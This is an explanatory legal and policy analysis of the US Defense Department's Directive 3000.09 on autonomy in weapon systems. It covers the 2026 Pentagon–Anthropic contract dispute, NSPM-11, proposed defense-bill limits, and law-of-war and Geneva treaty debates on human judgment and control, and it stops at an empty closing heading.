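Most of the rules discussed so far came to cover autonomous systems by accident, but the United States Department of Defense wrote a policy specifically for autonomy in weapon systems. It issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and reissued it with more detail in January 2023. The current text, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds the armed forces and the department's civilian offices, but not the CIA, police forces or companies that make weapons. Because the directive is internal policy, an outsider who sued the department for violating it would probably lose.

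### A functional definition

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This functional definition does not mention AI, sensors or engines, so it applies to old machines as well as new ones. The Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s.

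The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 referred to a "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time. The 2023 version dropped the word "human", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning stayed the same. Drafters should include such a definition, because without it one program could count as the operator of another.

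A semi-autonomous weapon is one that "is intended to only engage" targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may track, identify and rank those targets and time its shot. This definition depends on what the department intends, while the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, so some weapons fit both. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone, according to Just Security. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still decides whether it attacks.

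The directive exempts a weapon from the special approval that autonomous weapons need if the Defense Department does not intend it to act autonomously in any of its modes. The EU's AI Act similarly relied on a company's stated purpose until lawmakers added a test of what happens if the system fails. The directive has no such test, but it does forbid commanders to use a weapon outside the exempt categories without approval, and officials are supposed to record why they thought a weapon was exempt.

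### What the directive leaves out

The directive excludes cyber tools, mines, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, unexploded ordnance and anything that is not a weapon system. Some of these exclusions are easy to justify because the excluded item, such as an unguided shell, does not select targets.

The directive excludes mines, so it covers a gun turret that recognizes people with a camera but not a mine that does the same. The 1997 landmine treaty covers only the mine, and the United States is not a party to it. An American mine of this kind would therefore fall under neither, although other rules on mines, such as the 1996 protocol, would still apply.

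The cyber exclusion may matter more in the long run. A program that finds its own way through an enemy's networks and shuts down a power station is not covered, even if the station supplies a hospital. An unarmed drone that finds a tank and sends its position to a gun crew is not covered either. Excluding the drone is reasonable while a crew decides whether to fire, but much less so if the position goes straight to another machine. The definition is technology-neutral, but the exclusions name particular technologies, so a weapon can meet the definition and still be excluded.

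### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that designers leave commanders and operators able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not oblige a person to approve each attack, though many people believe it does. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said in 2021 that it did. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, replied that he was wrong. In 2026 a department official still told the news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

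The directive contains no such rule. Much of its text instead sets conditions for weapons that attack without an operator's further intervention.

The judgment has to concern the use of force, but a commander can exercise it well before any target appears. An officer exercises it, for example, by releasing a weapon over a stretch of sea for two hours, knowing that only enemy warships are there. Edward Briney also exercised judgment about using force when he aimed a shotgun at his bedroom door five weeks before anyone opened it. The phrase doesn't specify how much of the decision a person may make in advance. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version of the directive explains what level of judgment is appropriate or who determines it.

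Human Rights Watch also noticed that "will" had replaced "shall" throughout the requirement. A Pentagon official said the change followed the department's style guide. That was probably the only reason, but readers of a rule don't have the style guide at hand, and a drafter who means to impose a duty would do better to use "must".

The clauses around the phrase are more exact. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request the operator's input. Its controls must show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off. The 1907 convention on sea mines similarly required an unanchored mine to become harmless within an hour. The US policy lets the commander set the limits instead of fixing a number. This suits a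 policy that covers everything from ship defences to long-range drones, but testers have nothing to measure against until someone sets those limits.

### The senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development. Before it enters operational use, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

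The reviewers must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have examined the weapon, and that tests included an enemy trying to defeat it. Before approving the weapon for use, they must also confirm that programmers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly. A new review is necessary if the algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings "substantially differ" from those already approved. This is sensible because a software change can quickly make a reviewed weapon behave differently, but the rule leaves the department to decide which differences are substantial.

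Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 revision, described the directive to reporters as a set of requirements, not a ban on any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. He also said it did not cover the early phase of laboratory work and field experiments, where the most advanced programs were at the time.

Four kinds of weapon skip the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
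- supervised weapons that protect a crewed vehicle or a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- weapons that act on equipment without killing or striking anything, such as jammers

Both exemptions for defence apply only when the target is military equipment ("materiel"). They exist because an incoming missile may leave only a few seconds to react. But the exemption for uncrewed vessels does not require a sudden or massed attack, so the military can defend an uncrewed vessel under looser conditions than a crewed ship.

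The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Under the defense act for fiscal year 2026, the department must notify Congress's defense committees of any waiver within 30 days and give the reason and expected duration, according to AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The public learns much less, and in 2023 officials repeatedly refused to discuss which weapons had gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the reviewers reject any weapons or approve all of them.

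### Three systems under the directive

The following table applies these clauses to an armed drone that a pilot flies by remote control, a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor supervises, and software that assigns targets to other weapons.

| Question | Remotely flown drone | Supervised defensive gun | Targeting software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an autonomous weapon system? | No, if the pilot selects each target | Yes, because it can fire without further input | Arguable, if no person approves the targets |
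| Does it need senior review? | No | No | No, if a person approves each target |
| What would change the answer? | An update that lets it choose a new target after losing its signal | Using it against people, or to guard an empty warehouse | Removing the person who approves |

Under US military rules, a drone may steer itself towards the chosen target after its radio link fails and still count as semi-autonomous. The Ukrainian drones that struck airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025 worked in a similar way. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight and continue without a signal.

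The gun meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, but the directive exempts it from the full review because of how the navy uses it. The exemption is usefully narrow, since the same gun would need the full review if the navy aimed it at people or used it to guard an unoccupied warehouse. The sailor's supervision may add little when a missile is seconds away, and people who only watch a machine tend to lose attention, as the Uber crash in Tempe showed. But an object that radar shows closing on a warship at high speed is very unlikely to be a bystander, so the sailor's ability to identify it matters less.

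The software is harder to classify. If it ranks possible targets and an officer approves each one before a missile launches, no review is necessary, because the directive lists "cuing potential targets to operators" among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do. If the software instead sends targets directly to the missile without an officer, no operator has selected them, because the directive recognizes only people as operators.

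On one reading, the missile and the software that selects its targets form a single autonomous weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary supports this, since it defines a weapon system broadly enough to include the equipment that goes with the weapon. On the other reading, the two are separate. The software is "not a weapon system" and falls under an exclusion, while the missile only goes where it is sent. Together they could then select and strike targets without the approval that either would need to do both alone.

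### The dispute over targeting software

The question became urgent in 2026. In March the department made the Maven Smart System, its main software for intelligence and targeting, a permanent program. In July CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argued that officials still picture a drone or a missile when they read the directive, though the decision to strike is moving into the software that commands these weapons. Ukraine already uses about 400 types of drone, and its Delta software combines information from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians' reports. A commander still makes the final decision, but CSIS expects such software to select and strike targets without a commander's decision before long.

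CSIS proposes that the definition should cover any agent that can select and engage targets once activated, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one". This functional definition would close the gap between the missile and the software. But CSIS then adds that the definition would also cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This second test is much broader, because a program that decides which base receives ammunition first can lead to a kill, as can one that forecasts the weather. Three officials could not seriously review every such program, and they would soon need a long list of new exemptions.

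CSIS wants the United States to experiment with autonomous weapons now rather than slow their development, because Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine. It is unclear how much Russia has achieved. CSIS writes that nobody has yet fielded a fully autonomous drone and that Russia's V2U comes closest, but later says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Just Security describes the V2U as reportedly able to complete an attack alone, but its account relies partly on Ukrainian intelligence, an interested party.

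Just Security proposes a smaller change. Its best example concerns the phrase "specific target group". Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The question is whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

Under the directive's glossary, choosing "a general class of targets" or a particular model of tank does not count as selecting a target, so an order to attack any armoured vehicle would make the swarm autonomous. The directive does not cover a group that breaks up after the operator selects it. The selection is probably best read as ending when the group breaks up, because a drone that finds a lone tank in a wood must itself determine whether that tank was in the original group. A drafter could add that a selection lapses when the group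 disperses or after a fixed time, whichever comes first.

Just Security also finds it unclear how to classify AI agents that propose plans to commanders. If commanders really choose among the proposals, the text fairly clearly exempts such agents from senior review. Whether that exemption is acceptable is harder to judge, and depends on what the person who approves a target has time to do.

NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026. If ten officers had been approving attacks around the clock, each attack could have had about 14 minutes of one officer's attention. That might be enough, and planners surely prepared many of the attacks earlier. The same ten officers would have less than 90 seconds for each of 10,000 attacks. The directive treats both situations alike, since a person selected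 the target in each.

In the same war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had listed as a military facility, reportedly because their data were out of date. Whatever part AI played in this, an officer with 90 seconds is unlikely to ask how old the data are. Of the five human tasks, the officer can still refuse but has little chance to identify the target or hesitate.

A clause that dealt with both problems might read:

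> (1) Software that chooses a weapon's targets, or assigns targets to it, is part of that weapon system.
>
> (2) A person selects a target only if that person can see the evidence for it, has time to check that evidence, and is free to reject the target.

The first paragraph covers software that sends coordinates to a missile but not software that sends ammunition to a base. The second would classify some systems as autonomous even if an officer clicks "approve" every time. Commanders would object that checking the evidence takes too long in combat. They would be right about incoming missiles, but the existing exemptions already cover most of those cases. The phrase "has time" is weak because the department would have to set a minimum for each type of mission and would be under constant pressure to shorten it.

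### How "any lawful use" borrows the law

Commercial companies now supply much of the military's AI, and their terms can restrict its use more tightly than the directive does. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The order also implied that the department would reconsider its own earlier restraints.

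The phrase sounds like a limit, and it is one, but somebody else has to supply the content. Suppose an officer wants a model to choose targets for armed drones with no person approving them:

1. The contract has no list of forbidden uses, so the answer depends on whether the law forbids this one.
2. No American statute bans autonomous weapons. The law of war, the treaties and customs that limit how armed conflict is fought, restricts attacks with any weapon but does not specifically ban these.
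3. Directive 3000.09 requires a review but prohibits no weapon, and the department can waive the review or rewrite the directive.
4. The contract therefore permits the use once the department has approved it.

No one in this chain considered whether that model was fit to choose targets. Congress may have been silent because it approved, because its members disagreed, or because it had not yet addressed the subject. Under the contract, silence counts as permission in all three cases. Silent extensions of a permission deserve the most suspicion, and the department that benefits from this one also writes some of the rules the contract relies on.

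One advantage of the phrase is that its meaning changes with the law. If Congress banned a use, every contract with this wording would exclude that use immediately, without renegotiation.

Anthropic's contract barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the company refused to remove these restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, not that such weapons should never exist. On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk to national security and to bar defense contractors from working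 with it.

Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding it likely that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. But in April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under another procurement statute. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither settled whether the government may treat a supplier's safety restriction as a security risk.

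OpenAI reached an agreement with the department just as the department's dispute with Anthropic reached a crisis. The clause OpenAI published lets the department use the company's models for all lawful purposes. It adds that the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

That addition is weaker than it looks because it applies only where another rule requires human control. The directive requires appropriate human judgment, which is not the same as control. Anthropic's restriction had named the use itself, so it did not depend on other rules.

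OpenAI's wording includes one technique worth copying, which is to cite the directive by its 2023 date when referring to testing. The company argued that this would preserve the standard even if the department later changed its policy. A dated reference fixes the borrowed rule, whereas an undated one would include later amendments and so let the department alter the contract by changing its own directive. Drafters often overlook this choice. OpenAI also agreed to supply its models only through the cloud. This would make it hard to run one inside a drone that has lost its signal, but it would not stop a model in a data centre from assigning the drone a target beforehand.

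The department has a respectable argument for its position. Elected officials, not company executives, answer for military operations, and no commander wants a supplier to withdraw a system halfway through a war. CSIS similarly recommends that the military own its coordinating software so that "CEO-level decisions" cannot interrupt it. However, a manufacturer often knows better than its customer where a product fails. The Pentagon also did not need to punish the first supplier over the restriction, because it could buy from someone else and soon did. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites agreements with AI companies, announced on May 1, for the department's classified networks.

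### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which made much of the Pentagon's position government policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Exceptions may last no longer than a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many people consider this a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

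The obvious target of the ban on preventing use is a supplier with a remote off switch, but the ban might also cover a model that its maker has trained to refuse certain tasks. The memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and leaves commanders accountable for their use, but it gives no guidance for cases where a refusal is part of what makes a model reliable.

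The memorandum also gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which it must then review every year. The instruction calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but it does not mention human judgment or indicate which definitions to change.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, thought 90 days was too short. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake, and warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger accidents with hastily fielded systems. The United States could lose its bases in an allied country if an accident happened there. The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum supports constitutional rights in name only. Gallego's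 objections are practical ones that a general might share, and they may influence the Pentagon more than EPIC's complaint.

The 90 days ended on September 3. By early December the department had apparently not published a new directive, so the 2023 version is still the one to consult. The department may have finished a revision without releasing it, and the memorandum also provides for a classified annex. As with other review dates, the only consequence of missing this one is that the old text stays in force.

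The department has moved faster with the weapons themselves. On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials plan to choose the command's first permanent commander by January 7 and have the command operating by October 2027. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

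### The defense bill

Both chambers of Congress used the annual defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 to propose limits on military AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would forbid the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It sets requirements for supervising autonomous weapons, shutting them off and keeping records. According to NOTUS, it would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the department to report incidents to Congress. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a further provision, from Senator Mark Kelly, to keep people in authority over lethal force.

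Some of this would change little in practice, because the directive already requires procedures for switching off a weapon's functions and calls for technology that people can audit. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the directive's review and the department can rewrite the rest, while only Congress can amend a statute. A statute would also change the meaning of "any lawful use", because a use that violated it would no longer be lawful. A single provision could therefore restrict every AI supplier's contract, including those of suppliers that asked for no restriction.

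The nuclear ban covers a specific act and would be easy to understand, but "decide" is a narrow verb. An AI system that recommended a launch to a president with six minutes to respond would not have decided anything, so the ban would not cover the recommendation. Targeting software raises the same problem, and a careful drafter would add a rule on what the person must be able to see and check before deciding.

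The Senate text also repeats the directive's least precise term, "appropriate", without defining it. Judges have refined "reasonable care" case by case, but they rarely second-guess military judgments, so they would not do the same for "appropriate" if it became part of a statute. Enacting it would still give Congress a basis for questions at hearings.

The House Armed Services Committee's version would instead direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, links this extension to concern about AI that generates target lists. An analyst at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called it a "big change". The extension would probably cover the software that worries CSIS, but the House version leaves the wording to the department. The Senate version would specify more of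 the content and make it harder to change.

By mid-October, the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress was still working on it in early December. Until the bill becomes law, none of these provisions is binding, and the Senate committee's text is useful mainly as a model.

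### The case for flexible wording

The Pentagon avoids setting a fixed level of human judgment because the right level depends on the circumstances, as American diplomats at the United Nations explained in a 2016 statement that Just Security discusses. For example, a ship under missile attack needs a different kind of supervision from a drone searching a town for one man. Requiring a person to approve every shot would leave the ship unable to defend itself, while a rule loose enough for the ship would require far too little supervision of the drone.

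Flexible wording also lasts longer. The directive's functional definition dates from 2012, before anyone had built a large language model, and its main terms still make sense. Horowitz told NOTUS that he and his colleagues drafted the 2023 version to adapt to new technology. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said that a policy on military AI can be out of date within six months.

Critics reply that flexible wording benefits whoever interprets it. In Small Wars Journal, Tsotniashvili notes that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress. He adds that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems". The history of weapons rules gives him some support, since governments at war have usually read restrictions on themselves as narrowly as they could.

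The usual defence of general legal standards is harder to apply to the Pentagon's requirement of an appropriate level of judgment. Judges develop "reasonable care" in published decisions, but nobody outside the Pentagon can read a senior review. The same department builds the weapon, decides what level of judgment is appropriate, approves the weapon and chooses what to disclose. This arrangement may produce good decisions, and soldiers have strong reasons of their own to want weapons that hit only their intended targets. But outsiders cannot tell whether the standard is flexible or imposes no limit at all.

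The directive could keep the flexible phrase and still answer much of the criticism if it required reviewers to state in writing, for each weapon, who exercises judgment, when, with what information and for how many targets at a time. The level of judgment could then differ between the ship and the town, and an inspector general or a congressional committee could check whether a unit had complied. Horowitz trusts the military to want reliable weapons and is relaxed about the rewrite, but he thinks Congress should put the human role in decisions about force into law.

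## The law of war and the proposed autonomous weapons treaty

A weapon that passes the Pentagon's senior review must still comply with the law of war, which also binds armies that have no policy on autonomy. Most of the rules on attacks appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that more than 170 states have joined. The United States has not joined, but it accepts many of the same rules as customary law. These rules are technology-neutral because they govern attacks with any weapon. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the principles behind them apply to past, present and future weapons.

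In 2019 a group of government experts in Geneva made explicit that the existing law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons. Under the eleven guiding principles they agreed on, people remain responsible for complying with that law. Governments had not decided, however, what the law requires when nobody approves each attack.

### One proportionality decision

Three principles govern attacks. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians.

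Suppose a commander knows that an enemy rocket launcher is hidden somewhere in a town. At 9:00, when the streets are nearly empty, she releases a drone that will search for two hours and attack the launcher without further human approval. The launcher threatens a convoy due at 10:30. The drone finds it at 10:45, but by then the convoy has taken another road and thirty people are queuing at a bakery beside the launcher.

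1. Is the target a military objective? The drone may judge this well, because a rocket launcher has a distinctive shape.
2. How many civilians would the attack harm? Software can count the people in the queue, but it has to guess how many are inside the building, as a person would.
3. What would the attack gain? That depends on the convoy, which the drone knows nothing about. The launcher is still worth destroying, but much less urgently than at 9:00.
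4. Is the harm excessive? Lives and military advantage have no common unit, so somebody has to weigh one against the other.
5. Is there a less harmful way? A commander who was watching might wait for the launcher to drive off. The drone could wait too, but only if somebody had decided in advance how long a delay was acceptable.
6. Should the attack stop? The commander would probably call it off, but she doesn't know about the queue and the drone doesn't know about the convoy.

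The protocol places the duty to check targets and choose methods on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which plainly means people. The duty to stop is in the passive voice: an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. The text does not specify to whom this must be apparent. Software could therefore cancel the attack, just as it could press the brake under a rule that the brake had "to be depressed". For example, a drone could turn away from crowds, which would be welcome.

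The words "expected" and "anticipated" in the proportionality rule refer to what a person thinks at a particular moment. In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, trying General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected. A commander who launches a drone at 9:00 for a two-hour search may have good reason to expect little harm at that time, but a court might still find that she should have foreseen a queue at a bakery during the search. The law doesn't specify how long her expectation remains valid, and a drone that can search for two days would make this problem much worse.

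An army could try to reduce the judgment to a number in advance. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes reports that Israel's Lavender software generated tens of thousands of possible human targets in Gaza, that operators spent about twenty seconds on each, and that the rules allowed up to 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-ranking Hamas member. At that pace, one officer could approve 10,000 targets in 56 hours, and at the reported error rate of 10 percent, about 1,000 of them would be mistakes. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, since people approved the targets, but a machine could apply a fixed allowance for civilian deaths without human approval. Such an allowance leaves out the third step, because a person's rank does not show what a particular attack would gain.

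The proportionality rule is written as a prohibition, but it also allows an attacker who satisfies it to kill civilians lawfully. Armies usually apply it one attack at a time, so a thousand attacks that are each expected to kill two civilians might all satisfy it, and no separate rule limits the total.

### Weapons reviews and the Martens clause

Article 36 of the protocol obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. This easily covers autonomous weapons, since the duty falls on the state and the article doesn't mention an operator. But it relies on somebody else to apply the rules on attacks later. A lawyer who reviews a rifle considers whether its bullets cause needless suffering and leaves it to the soldier to aim at the right person. If the weapon chooses its own targets, the lawyer must also find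 out how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank, and in what weather. The lawyer then makes some of the judgments a commander would otherwise make, perhaps years before the attack.

A software update can make a weapon's legal review out of date. France and the United States told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the Geneva experts had more work to do on reviewing modified weapons, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. States also review their own weapons and need not publish the results, and many do not appear to have a regular review procedure.

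Under the Martens clause, named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at The Hague in 1899, people in cases that no treaty covers remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Human Rights Watch has argued that fully autonomous weapons violate both the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. That argument is hard to fit with the clause's limit to cases no treaty covers, because governments agreed in 2019 that existing law already covers these weapons. Many lawyers also doubt that the clause can ban a weapon by itself. Campaigners can cite it as a reason to seek a ban, but it would not have helped the commander decide what to do about the launcher.

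### The case that existing law is enough

Russia, the United States and Türkiye have defended existing law most clearly in the recent talks. In September, Russia said that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Accurate weapons may well spare civilians, which is a reason to permit weapons that pass a test, but Russia's position would let each state write its own test.

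According to the Lieber Institute, American delegates make three arguments:

- Existing law already requires human judgment for distinction, proportionality and precaution.
- A fixed standard of control would handicap the United States against enemies who ignore it.
- Commanders, operators and the people who approve a weapon remain accountable throughout.

The first argument is correct but leaves much unresolved, as the drone example shows. The commander exercised judgment at 9:00, but the people in the queue needed somebody to exercise it at 10:45. The second argument applies to any restraint in war, including those the United States already accepts. The strongest American point is that no single threshold suits every weapon, which is why the directive's wording is flexible.

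Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. India's position was softer. It wanted more time for structured discussion, and rules that keep pace with the technology without stigmatizing it or hindering legitimate research. China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

### The case for specific rules

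The UN and ICRC's *Joint call by the UN Secretary General*, first issued in 2023, argued that without a specific agreement, states can disagree about how the general rules apply. Austria made the same point in September 2026, warning against a "myriad of national approaches". Varella (2026) reports in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* that Pakistan argued governments should judge a safeguard by whether it meets present challenges, not by whether its words appear in older law.

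The ICRC, the Red Cross body that acts as guardian of the law of war, gives a further reason in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026): users of these weapons will probably not know who or what they will strike, or when and where. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore proposed two rules that go beyond existing law.

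One rule proposed by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC took the trigger wording from the definition of an anti-personnel mine but dropped the reference to mines, so its rule would also cover a gun turret triggered in the same way, which the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty does not cover. The ICRC argues that a machine could easily fail to recognize a soldier who is wounded or surrendering, and that police forces and armed groups would also acquire such weapons.

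The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A bus is a military target only while soldiers are using it, and an autonomous drone might strike it after it has gone back to carrying schoolchildren.

The American objection to a single threshold largely doesn't apply to these proposals, because they limit what the weapon may attack rather than set a level of control. But they would not have saved the people outside the bakery, because a rocket launcher is military by nature, so the drone could still have attacked it. A limit on how long the drone could search would have helped more. The ICRC has recommended limits on duration and area since 2021.

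Bangladesh argued that states give up weapons when doing so serves their security better than keeping them. This claim fits the history of exploding bullets and sea mines. It also explains why smaller states have found the argument more persuasive than states that expect to build the best drones.

### What the Geneva experts wrote

The experts met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members and separate protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other weapons. Their mandate from 2024 to 2026 was to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so they could discuss the wording without settling whether the instrument would be legally binding. They adopted a final set of elements by consensus on September 4, 2026.

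The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) called its definition a "characterization" to leave room for changes. The version in the group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) covers a combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. In a debate on a later draft, which the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcribes, Nigeria praised the characterization as "technologically neutral". It is also usefully broader than the Pentagon's definition because it covers a combination of components that work together, so a missile and the software that chooses its targets would fairly clearly count as one system.

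Some delegations wanted the definition to depend on a weapon's purpose or primary function. Before the adoption, the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, stated for the record that the group had considered this approach but not accepted it. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that what matters is "what a system is capable of doing". An army could not take a weapon outside the definition by promising to keep an operator in charge, as the American directive allows. The drafters of the 1997 landmine treaty closed a similar gap by dropping the word "primarily".

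The definition excludes a weapon that attacks a "specific group of targets" chosen by people. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", which would make clear that a person had picked each one. Ireland saw a loophole, because an operator's assessment of the targets becomes less reliable the longer the weapon travels and searches. The chair kept the original word order and explained that the phrase means a group the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. His explanation helps with a formation that stays together but does not settle what happens once its tanks scatter, and the American wording has the same weakness.

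The experts divided their rules into two tiers. Under the July draft, the first tier included a ban on using an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be "anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. The second tier regulated all other autonomous weapons by requiring human judgement and control, realistic testing, and predictable and traceable functioning. The ban adds little in substance, since indiscriminate attacks are already illegal, but it would make it harder for a government to argue that an unpredictable weapon is lawful until it strikes the wrong target.

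The drafters also had to decide whether human control was an existing duty or a new one. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes how, in December 2025, the chair moved human control from the part on existing law to the part on rules specific to these weapons. The same revision made the clause on bias more technology-neutral by removing a reference to AI models, so that it would also cover other sources of bias.

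### Human judgement and control in five versions

In March 2026 the United States refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella. The July draft nevertheless required "human judgement and control". By September the chair, the United States and Türkiye were all describing the agreed concept as "control and human judgment". In the July wording, "human" can apply to both nouns, but in the September wording it applies only to judgment, so a government could argue that software may exercise the control. The change may well have been a concession needed to secure American agreement.

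| Source | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | How early a person may judge, and for how many targets |
| Geneva draft, July 2026 | "human judgement and control" | How much control is enough, although the draft listed four measures |
| Geneva text as delegates described it, September 2026 | "control and human judgment" | Whether a person must exercise the control |
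| Britain, 2022 | "context-appropriate human involvement" | Whether the person involved can stop the attack |
| NATO, 2021 | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Who judges, although NATO adds "clear human responsibility" |

Britain's phrase comes from a defence ministry policy on AI. "Involvement" is the weakest noun in the table because it covers even a technician who loads the map data. NATO's strategy is better on stopping a machine because it calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The strategy's main phrase closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 principles for AI, as did the American offer in March.

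British military doctrine from 2017 shows how the same definition can come to cover different systems as technology changes. It reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". No weapon could do that then, so by its own definition Britain had no autonomous weapons to regulate. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that other governments' definitions were much less demanding. A drone with a language model on board might arguably meet the 2017 definition now.

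The final Geneva text leaves out some of the detail the ICRC wanted to keep. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama said the text lacked practical guidance on how to apply judgment and control. Italy noted that the text allows people to exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". If releasing a drone at 9:00 counts as indirect control over what it does at 10:45, the text would do little to protect the people outside the bakery.

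### The November 2026 conference

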